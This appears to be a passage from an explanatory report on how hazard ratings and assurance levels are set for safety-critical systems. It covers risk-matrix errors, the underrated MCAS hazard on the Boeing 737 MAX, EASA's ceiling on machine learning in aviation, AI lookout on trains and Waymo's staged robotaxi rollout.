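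The hazard with the lowest rating carries the most risk, at least twice as much as either of the others. In all three rows, frequency and severity add up to 0.75. Among hazards with that sum, every one rated low carries more risk than every one rated medium, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong. A coin toss would get half of them right. The matrix fails here because frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so the more severe hazards are rarer. Such a correlation is common in safety work because people put the most effort into preventing the worst accidents.

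*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes a second example from Cox, which compares two fuel leaks on an American military scale. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. This ranking is wrong if the harm depends on the total amount of fuel, as it might for polluted ground. If the main danger is fire, a single large spill could well be worse, and the ranking may be right.

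Cox also set three conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors. Every hazard in the top category must carry more risk than every hazard in the bottom one, a small change must never move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and equal risks must get the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a 3×3 matrix meets these conditions. It gives the top rating only to the corner with the highest frequency and severity, and the bottom rating to the whole lowest-frequency row and the whole lowest-severity column. A hazard in the lowest frequency band would therefore get the bottom rating even if it could kill hundreds of people.

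Aviation engineers avoid this result because they set the assurance level by severity alone, whereas Cox's proof applies to rankings meant to reflect frequency times severity, as hospital matrices usually are. ISO 26262 has a related problem at the boundaries between classes. It puts a failure that 90% of drivers could handle in controllability class C2 and one that 89% could handle in C3, so a difference of one percentage point in an estimate can move the ASIL by a whole level.

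How much this matters in practice depends on the hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions, where frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The real infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low, and the researchers found a reversal only after they added invented infections that fitted the same trend. But the riskiest infection in the low category carried 1,000 times the risk of the least risky. Vatanpour and colleagues would use the matrix to inform decisions but not let it drive them. That seems right where people have real frequencies to check the matrix against, though they rarely do for a new AI system.

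### The rating of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show what one wrong rating can lead to. MCAS, which was conventional software and not AI, moved the horizontal stabilizer in the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and all 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

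According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated this "major" in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued.

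The investigations differ slightly on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), reporting on the Indonesian investigation, gives the assumption as within three seconds. The American congressional inquiry, House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), gives it as four seconds. The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but it draws on Boeing's internal documents.

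Those documents show that Boeing's engineers knew how much the rating depended on reaction time. In 2012 they tested a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a tight turn. One pilot reacted in about four seconds, and they rated the failure hazardous. Another took more than ten seconds and found it catastrophic. An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating to catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but they did not raise it. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result, and the House Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

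Boeing's simulator tests also left out much of what the pilots would face. They moved the stabilizer without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the controls, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Pilots could control the failure, but Boeing could not count on every crew to do so. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabilizer's electric motor.

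In March 2016, during development, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the limit on each stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, more than the original safety assessment had specified. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept MCAS in the same hazard class.

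The lower rating reduced the work Boeing had to do. According to the Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, a "major" rating did not require two detailed analyses that are compulsory for hazardous and catastrophic failures. One examines each way a component can fail, and the other traces every combination of faults that could lead to the accident. The rating also allowed the failure to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, which the FAA's single-failure rule would have prohibited under a catastrophic rating.

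Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and an unfinished FAA review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. But an international panel of aviation authorities found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times. Two assessors who followed that guidance could have agreed on a rating of "major", so agreement between raters is not enough to show that a rating is right.

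### Four sources of error and how to reduce them

Assessors can only guess how often a new kind of vehicle will meet a dangerous situation. Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose the highest class, E4. But for the pod's collision, the groups disagreed more about exposure than about severity or controllability. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that the class definitions allow such disagreement. Class E2 covers situations that the great majority of drivers meet a few times a year, while E3 covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 tow a trailer four times a year and the other ten do so 200 times. Towing then fits E2, because the great majority do it a few times a year, but it also fits E3, because the average is about twice a month.

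A shared list of situations helps assessors agree on familiar uses. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue by the German car makers' association that assigns exposure classes to typical driving situations. For a use with no history, a developer can start at E4, the highest class, and lower it only when records of real trips justify it. This follows the standard's preference for conservative ratings. Starting high costs money, because each extra class of exposure can raise the ASIL by a level. It also stops being useful if engineers rate everything E4 and never revisit the ratings, because they then have no ranking.

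The way a system is used can also change after the developer has rated it. This happened to MCAS before it entered service, when Boeing extended a function for high speeds to low ones, and it can happen to a medical product afterwards if hospitals use it beyond its declared purpose. Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues call the ISO 26262 hazard analysis "static in nature", meaning that it is not updated once the vehicle is in service. The remedy is to rate the system again after deployment, at fixed intervals and whenever its users, region or connected equipment change. The operator has to report such changes to the developer. A new rating should also start from the hazards rather than the old class. Boeing reassessed MCAS in 2016, but its simulator tests left out the same alerts.

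Companies have commercial reasons to prefer a lower class. Khastgir and colleagues write that high ASILs add so much development cost that the car industry is always "driven towards lower ASIL values". According to the House report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing decided in 2013 not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function" because it feared higher costs and more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

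The usual answer is to have a second team rate the hazards independently. Khastgir and colleagues see the merit of this but think car makers lack the time and people to do it for everything. In a less demanding version, the second team would rate only the hazards where a difference of one class greatly changes the work required, and would not see the first team's ratings. The SAFARI reviewers could see the existing ratings, which is one reason to be cautious about their 90%. In AI, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found no criticality analysis in a published Google DeepMind safety case and made their own. It recommends that reviewers always do this and compare the result with the developer's. Independent raters also need the test data, because an outsider who had seen only Boeing's summary rating would not have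 known about the pilot who took ten seconds.

The last error is to overrate the human backup. An assessor may assume that the driver will be alert, but *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* predicts that automation will leave drivers less available to take over. Assessors can also overrate pilots who don't know that a system exists. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that 737 MAX pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

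Developers can test the human backup instead of assuming it will work. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. If 29 typical drivers face a failure without warning and all of them handle it, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would, which is the threshold for C2. The threshold for C1 is 99%, which requires about 300 drivers who all handle the failure. Few simulator studies are that large, so a C1 rating will often rest on judgement.

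When a test of that size is impractical, a developer can rate the hazard twice, once assuming that people respond quickly and once assuming that they respond late. If the ratings are the same, the assumption about response time doesn't matter much. If they differ, the developer should either use the higher rating or change the design so that a slow response is no longer dangerous. For MCAS, a second sensor and a limit on repeated activations would have made the pilots' reaction time much less important.

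## How is AI assured and introduced in aircraft, air traffic control and trains?

Aviation regulators are allowing machine learning in less critical functions first, because engineers do not yet have accepted ways to produce the evidence required for the most critical functions. In Europe, EASA has capped the assurance level of any component that contains machine learning. In the United States, the FAA has started with individual low-risk projects. Railways can instead let AI monitor the track and stop the train, but not override the signalling.

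### EASA's ceiling on machine learning

EASA set the upper limit in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. The paper is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what evidence the agency expects. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover.

The ceiling depends on the level of each item (a piece of software or hardware inside a larger system). Aircraft items have an item development assurance level (IDAL), which uses the same letters as DAL. Air traffic software has two scales of its own, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the most demanding.

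| How the model learns | Highest level in aircraft | Highest level in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: from examples with the right answers attached | IDAL C | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| Unsupervised: from examples without answers | IDAL D | SWAL 4 or AL 5 |

Supervised learning can therefore be used in functions whose failure would be "major", but not in functions whose failure could kill. EASA sets this limit because it has little operating experience with its own guidance, and because nobody has yet settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. The methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature. For example, if a program groups flights by similarity, engineers have no list of correct groups to check it against.

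A company can't meet the ceiling by adding a backup. In ordinary aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop two independent items to a lower assurance level than the function they share, as car makers do when they split an ASIL. EASA doesn't allow this for items inside an "AI/ML constituent", its term for a learned model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. This is stricter than the car industry's practice of using a simple, highly assured monitor to guard a neural network developed to a low level.

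### What the later proposals would change

EASA has since proposed two texts relevant to the ceiling on AI criticality. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in an aviation training magazine, EASA explains that the proposal bans safety-related systems from learning while in operation and initially limits how critical an AI system may be.

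The limit may be looser than Issue 02's. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. That wording keeps machine learning out of IDAL A but would allow some uses at IDAL B, which Issue 02 excluded. The post also lists hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with explicit rules, as excluded where its safety impact is high.

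The second text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It also covers systems that work without a person present.

In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals. Issue 02 therefore contains the latest ceiling that EASA has issued in final form. A company planning an IDAL C function can work to that ceiling now, but planning an IDAL B function would mean relying on a proposed rule that may still change.

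### Who decides, and how bad failure would be

EASA gives an AI system an assurance level based on how bad a failure would be, as it does for any avionics. It also assigns an AI level based on how much authority the system has.

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A and 1B | Improves the information a person sees (1A) or helps them choose an action (1B) | Makes every decision and carries it out |
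| 2A and 2B | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Safeguards it from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

Both grades affect what the developer has to show. For example, a display that highlights nearby aircraft for the pilot (1A) and a system that taxis the aircraft while the pilot watches (2A) need equally rigorous evidence about their data and training if both are at IDAL C. The taxiing system also needs evidence that a pilot will notice a wrong turn and can stop it in time. If the display were at IDAL D instead, its developer would have less to prove about the model, but the pilot's role would be the same.

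The FDA's two axes for generative AI are similar, but the FDA has not said how to combine them. EASA attaches a list of objectives to each grade, but every developer must do the full "trustworthiness analysis" whatever the grades. This analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics.

The two grades are partly linked, because people have less chance to correct a system with more authority, so the same error can be more severe. Progress towards the higher AI levels may be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B in 2050.

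EASA proposes a separate test for AI tools that are not installed on aircraft, based on whether anyone relies on their output without checking it. If engineers fully and independently verify the output, EASA may not require them to qualify the tool. If they use the output directly in safety-related work, they must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

### Learning assurance, step by step

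Because developers cannot trace the numbers in a neural network to written requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance". This is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. The steps below use a hypothetical camera system that finds the runway during an approach as an example.

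#### Stating where the system must work

The developer first defines the operational domain of the whole system, such as daytime approaches to paved runways in visibility above 5 km. The developer then derives from this the operational design domain of the learned component, described in terms of what the network receives. For the camera system, this would include image brightness, sun height, camera tilt and distance to the runway.

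The second description is harder to write than the first. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes deriving it from the operational domain, a breakdown of the system's functions and a description of how people will use the system, and tries this on collision avoidance. A mistake in the second description carries through to every later step. If it omits wet runways that reflect a low sun, for example, nobody will collect pictures of them or test the network on them.

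#### Collecting and checking the data

The data must then cover that domain. If the developer distinguishes four kinds of weather, five light conditions, six distances and 20 types of runway, there are 2,400 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would total 240,000. Pictures of rare combinations will be the hardest to get.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that EASA expects the data to be complete, accurate and correctly labeled, with records of where all of it came from. The three work for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

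Developers also have to keep the training, validation and test data independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces hundreds of nearly identical ones in a single landing. If a developer splits these images at random, the test set will contain near copies of the training images, and the network will score well even if it has only memorised those landings. The developer should put all the images from a landing in the same set, and preferably all the images from an airport.

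#### Training the model

The developer trains the model on the ground and then freezes it. Records must let an auditor trace each version of the model to the data and settings that produced it. EASA requires the developer to qualify the training software only if they use it as evidence that the model is sound. Otherwise, the evidence must come from testing the finished model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as the preferred approach.

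#### Showing that it works on new inputs

A good test score is an estimate, so EASA also asks for a limit on how far performance in service could fall below it. One standard limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a developer tests a frozen model on *n* independent examples, then with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(3.0 ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 test pictures, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million pictures, because a margin one tenth the size needs 100 times as many examples. For models that rarely make errors, other formulas give a smaller margin. All these formulas assume that the test pictures come from the same mix of conditions the aircraft will meet in service, so the result is only as reliable as the first two steps.

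The developer must also show that small disturbances, such as camera noise or a raindrop on the lens, do not change the network's output much. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to demonstrate generalisation, data coverage and robustness. EASA treats these as separate problems because a network can do well on average and still be very sensitive to particular disturbances.

#### Checking the model that actually flies

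Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small, certified computer in the aircraft. The conversion often rounds the network's numbers, which can change some of its outputs. For example, if the network outputs "runway" only when a score is above 0.500, and rounding lowers that score from 0.501 to 0.499, it will no longer detect the runway.

The developer therefore has to verify both the trained model and the converted version. Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. EASA's process adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can compare the two versions properly only after integrating the model into the wider system. Approval does not automatically extend to a different onboard computer.

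#### Explaining and monitoring it in service

A pilot needs to know at the right moment that the system can no longer detect the runway. An accident investigator needs far more detail, possibly including which parts of the picture influenced the network. EASA asks for both kinds of explanation but accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk in some other way.

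After approval, the operator records data and checks it for falling performance or conditions outside the design domain. This monitoring is the main defence against unnoticed degradation, which can occur even though the model is frozen, because airports, cameras and traffic change. Any new version has to go through a controlled change process.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel depends on its weight, the wind and the temperature. Collins built a system that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network because a conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing.

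Collins deliberately chose a low-stakes function. The adviser is at DAL D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot decides. A poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and in controlled airspace the pilot also needs clearance from air traffic control before changing level. The company and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting anyone at much risk.

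The FAA handled the adviser through an issue paper, a document that records a new certification question and an agreed way to answer it. Collins first submitted a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results against requirements. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved. The FAA did not relax the standard for the network even though it was only a small part of a larger software product.

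The approved method shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its existing process, but engineers can learn much less from it about networks that interpret pictures. A conventional algorithm for cruise levels already existed, so engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs and compare it with the network's. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible picture of a runway, so engineers can't check a network that interprets those pictures in the same way.

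The agreement also covers only DAL D, where the FAA requires the least evidence of any level that has objectives. It gives engineers practice with data records and test measures, but doesn't establish how much evidence would be enough at DAL B.

### How the FAA's route differs from EASA's

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down, because the agency writes general guidance before it approves applications. They call the FAA's approach bottom-up, because it draws general lessons from individual projects.

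| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General guidance and objectives | A company's proposed application |
| Tool for early projects | Special conditions and certification review items | Issue papers |
| Limit on criticality | A stated ceiling | Low-criticality functions first, such as those at DAL D |
| Models that keep learning in service | Not allowed in safety-related systems | Left until later |
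| Main interest | How the developer produced the model | What the finished model does |

The FAA and EASA differ less in practice than they appear to. EASA also handles early projects case by case, and its programme manager for AI has described work on several certification projects, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Both agencies want static models, and neither accepts weaker assurance for a learned component. EASA's approach lets a company see the likely requirements before it invests. The FAA's approach tests requirements on a real product before they are applied generally, but another company may not know whether an agreement made for Collins would apply to its own system.

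The last row of the table is a disagreement about evidence. For conventional software, the FAA accepts careful development as grounds for confidence. For machine learning, it worries that a draft international standard concentrates too much on development and too little on the model that results. It has told companies to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model. Applied to a cruise-level adviser, they might look like this (the examples are invented):

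| Characteristic | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | It agrees with the conventional algorithm to within 500 feet |
| Behaviour | It gives a sensible level inside its design domain, and no advice if the entered weight is impossible |
| Expected error | Its average error on new flights is below 200 feet |
| Level of confidence | The developer has 95% confidence in that average |
| Sensitivity | An extra 100 kg of fuel does not move the recommendation by 4,000 feet |
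| Data completeness | The data cover every permitted weight, wind and temperature |

An outsider can check these requirements more easily than a development record, and they would reveal a model that performs badly despite a well-documented process. They work less well for a camera system, where "data completeness" would mean covering every permitted picture. Perception systems need both development records and measurements on the finished model, because the measurements are only as informative as the data behind them.

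The draft standard is ED-324/ARP6983, written by a joint European and American committee that includes regulators. Its first edition covers only IDAL C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. In 2025 the committee expected to publish it in mid-2026, but slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), give the end of the year. EASA needs the standard in time for its rulemaking under the AI Act. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning too expensive to use. Their employers have an interest in avoiding that cost, but duplicate work is a problem for any manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic.

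### Air traffic control

In air traffic control, the same prediction can have very different consequences depending on who uses it. Issue 02 includes a worked example of a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists such predictions as relevant to flow management, which plans how many flights enter each area, and to conflict detection, which looks for aircraft about to come too close.

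If the model predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft climbs at only 1,500, it will be 2,000 feet lower than predicted after four minutes. This hardly matters to a flow manager planning two hours ahead, who may see the flight enter an area a little later than expected. But controllers usually keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically when they are close horizontally, so a 2,000-foot error could hide a conflict, or create a false one that distracts the controller from a real one.

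A developer who assured the model for flow management therefore can't simply reuse that approval for conflict detection. Issue 02 allows machine learning in conflict detection only if the hazard analysis rates the learned items at SWAL 3 or below. A separate conventional alarm or an attentive controller might justify that rating for the whole function, but the analysis would have to show that the controller has time to notice the error, the kind of assumption that proved wrong with MCAS.

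### Credit for making flying safer

Certifiers usually assess what happens when a system fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. Issue 03 proposes an exception for AI, called "net safety benefit", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum level, and an EASA governance board would judge each case.

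EASA writes that some AI applications reduce existing risks or make possible safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. In the same paper, it insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These statements are compatible if safety means the total number of accidents, but they conflict if it means the amount of evidence behind each component.

Suppose aircraft without a new warning system would have ten runway collisions over some period. The system would prevent six and cause one by distracting pilots, leaving five. If a higher assurance level delayed the system until after that period, the delay would result in five more collisions. But this argument against the higher level depends on the estimate that the system would cause only one collision. If it would cause seven, there would be 11 collisions, more than without the system. Assurance would reveal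 such an error, so a developer can't use the expected benefit to justify skipping the checks behind the estimate.

Records of use could help with this. Mefby reports that Issue 03 allows shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Engineers could count the collisions it would have warned about and its false alarms. They would not learn how pilots react to the warnings, because the pilots never see them.

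How much a developer would save depends on the starting level. For conventional software, dropping from Level C to Level D removes far more objectives than dropping from B to C. For machine learning, the drop from B to C could be worth more, because Issue 02 allows supervised learning at C but not at B. If EASA applied this ceiling after the reduction, a net safety benefit would allow machine learning in functions that are now closed to it. If EASA applied the ceiling first, the reduction would only make certification cheaper for functions where machine learning is already allowed.

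### What pilots object to

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and keep full oversight. It warns against rules that give AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. Taken literally, this position would allow AI Level 1 but rule out Level 2, in which the system may choose and carry out actions while a person watches.

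The objection is to giving authority to software whose behaviour nobody can fully explain, since pilots already let conventional autopilots fly for hours. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also warns that an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of its design domain, or give a made-up one without warning the pilot. Learning assurance only partly addresses these failures at the edge of the domain, because detectors of unfamiliar inputs are unreliable. The problem is smaller for a cruise-level adviser than for a camera-based system, because a simple program can check the adviser's few numerical inputs against fixed limits.

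The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. EASA agrees that AI should be as safe as other systems, but developers can't apply the existing methods, such as coverage tests, unchanged. A requirement for full explanations would exclude most deep neural networks. EASA is more permissive and lets a developer make up for an incomplete explanation with other protections.

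EASA does accept the pilots' main practical point. In its September 2026 paper, it says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts and a workable way to take over. Opinion in the wider industry is also cautious. CAPA reports that 66.7% of respondents to an EASA survey on AI ethics rejected at least one of the survey's scenarios. That figure depends on which scenarios EASA chose, so it does not mean that two thirds oppose AI in aviation.

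Manufacturers need recordings of real flights to train their models. The association also wants them to use pilots' data only with collective consent, and never for punishment or unrelated commercial purposes. Punishment could harm safety too, because pilots who fear it may be less willing to report mistakes.

### Driverless trains

Railway signalling keeps trains apart without AI. Trackside equipment reserves a stretch of line for one train, and a protection system on board brakes if the train is about to go too fast or run past the end of that stretch. Engineers develop these functions to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. Metros in several cities have used such systems to run trains without drivers for decades, with fences, tunnels and platform doors to keep people off the track.

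A regional line is more open, and signalling doesn't detect a fallen tree, a walker or a cow, so the driver has to look out for them. In safe.trAIn, a Siemens-led German research project that began in 2022, engineers worked on replacing the driver's lookout on regional trains with AI perception and on how to argue that it is safe.

In this kind of design, the perception system stays outside the signalling. It can request braking, but it can't cancel a braking command or extend the stretch of line that the signalling has reserved.

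| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Perception misses a fallen tree | The train may hit the tree, but the signalling still keeps it away from other trains |
| Perception reports an obstacle that isn't there | The train stops needlessly, and the signalling holds back the train behind |
| The train loses contact with the signalling | The protection system stops the train at the latest at the end of its reserved stretch, even if the camera shows a clear track |

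This lets engineers leave the SIL 4 functions largely as they are and keep neural networks out of them. It works because a train, unlike an aircraft in the air, can stop safely in most places, although a long halt in a smoky tunnel can be dangerous.

The separation does not make the perception system harmless. A missed car on a level crossing can kill its occupants and derail the train, and the signalling offers no protection against that unless the crossing has its own obstacle detector. Engineers still have to decide how reliable the lookout must be. They can use a human driver as the benchmark, but a driver often can't prevent a collision either, because trains take so long to stop. With steady braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, the distances are:

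| Speed | Braking distance |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m |
| 100 km/h | 551 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m |

A train travelling at 40 km/h can avoid hitting a person if its camera recognises them at 150 metres. At 160 km/h, it would need to detect them almost a mile away, often around a curve. A perception system as good as a driver could therefore replace the driver's lookout at that speed, but fences and bridges would still provide most of the protection.

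False alarms are the other difficulty. If a network processes ten pictures a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one of every 10,000, it will stop the train about every 17 minutes. Engineers can require the obstacle to appear in five pictures in a row, which removes many one-off errors but delays braking by about half a second, or 14 metres at 100 km/h. This requirement does little about a shadow that looks like a person in every picture. After each stop, somebody has to decide whether the train can go on, so a driverless line still needs enough remote staff to handle many stopped trains at once.

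## How are driverless vehicles assured and introduced on public roads?

Companies already use machine learning on public roads in functions whose failure can kill. A Waymo robotaxi relies on machine learning to perceive the street, and it has no human driver to correct errors. EASA's limit would rule out a comparable system in an aircraft.

### Why roads have no ceiling

By law, an aircraft manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a new type, while American car makers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. Aircraft also fly well without machine learning, so regulators lose little by delaying it, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself through a busy city without machine learning.

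Human driving is also an easier safety standard to beat than airline flying. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) puts American traffic deaths at more than 40,000 a year. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, an American research organisation, in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

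Developers rely on a safety case and staged release rather than a ceiling like EASA's, which limits how bad a single failure can be. A company starts with a few cars on easy roads, then adds cars, districts and speeds as evidence accumulates. Staged release limits how many cars are exposed to a fault before the company finds it, but the first driverless car could still kill someone on its first day.

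### Three standards and a closed lane

Three standards help developers build the safety case. Suppose a driverless car enters a freeway lane that a road crew has closed with cones.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies if nothing in the car was broken. If a camera cable had come loose, the incident would fall under ISO 26262. But the camera may have worked perfectly while the software mistook a few widely spaced cones for litter. ISO 21448 calls such cones a "triggering condition". It asks developers to look for these conditions and sorts driving situations into four groups:

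| | Developers know about it | Developers don't know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | They change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test the result | They search for it with road tests and simulation |
| Not hazardous | They check that the car keeps handling it well | It does no harm, but they may find it during the search |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can estimate how often situations they don't know about will turn up. One statistical method divides the hours driven by the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once. If 10,000 hours of driving produced 40 such kinds, the fleet should meet a new kind about every 250 hours, though most of these will be harmless.

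UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists topics that a developer's safety case must address, such as road works, maintenance and misuse. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a failure rate. It calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. If the developer claims that the car recognises closed lanes, every entry into one counts against the claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

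ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned components. Developers write safety requirements for a component, such as the distance at which it must detect a cone, and then show that the data, training and tests support them. In the example, they would check whether the training pictures included closures at night, in rain and with cones missing. This resembles EASA's learning assurance but sets no upper limit.

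The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and none of them sets an acceptable number of crashes per mile, so developers have to set and defend that limit themselves.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has published descriptions of how it decides that its cars are ready. The top-level goal of its safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo explains that it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the evidence against them before deployment. It repeats the assessment for each new software and hardware configuration, at three layers:

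- Architecture covers the vehicle and its equipment, such as whether the car can still brake after a computer fails.
- Behaviour covers how the car drives, such as whether it avoids a cyclist who swerves.
- Operations covers how the company runs the fleet, including its remote staff.

A release must meet the company's approval guidelines. The safety case also includes an assessment of whether this approval process is sound, and crash data from the road later provide a check on both.

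One of the behavioural tests compares the car with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

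Such reconstructions leave out crashes that only a computer would cause. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or hand back control are routine for people. A company therefore needs road tests as well as a library of accidents involving human drivers.

Outsiders can read about the method, but Waymo sets the criteria and judges whether a release meets them. It has had some parts audited. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, reviewed its remote assistance, in which staff advise cars in ambiguous situations, and found that it followed industry best practice. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, still wants companies to disclose how much people help the cars, because this could affect estimates of the software's safety.

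### From supervised testing to freeways

Waymo first tests in a new area with a trained specialist behind the wheel. It then removes the specialist and usually carries its own employees before it accepts the public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists the company's driverless mileage by year, and Waymo's page gives the totals up to June 2026.

| Area | Public driverless service began | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Total through June 2026 |
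|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

In each city, the company drove few miles in the first year and then expanded quickly. A fault that causes one injury per million miles would probably not have shown up in any of those first years. At Phoenix's 2024 mileage, the same fault would have caused about 20 injuries in a year.

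Freeways came last, with Waymo starting driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix in 2024 and opening them to the public in November 2025. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but a car at 65 mph has about 3.4 times the kinetic energy of one at 35 mph, and stopping in a lane is much more dangerous. Using crash reports from driverless and supervised cars, Teoh and colleagues judged that 18% of reported crashes on roads with limits up to 25 mph were serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 44% where the limit was above 45 mph.

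### 271 million miles and the human benchmark

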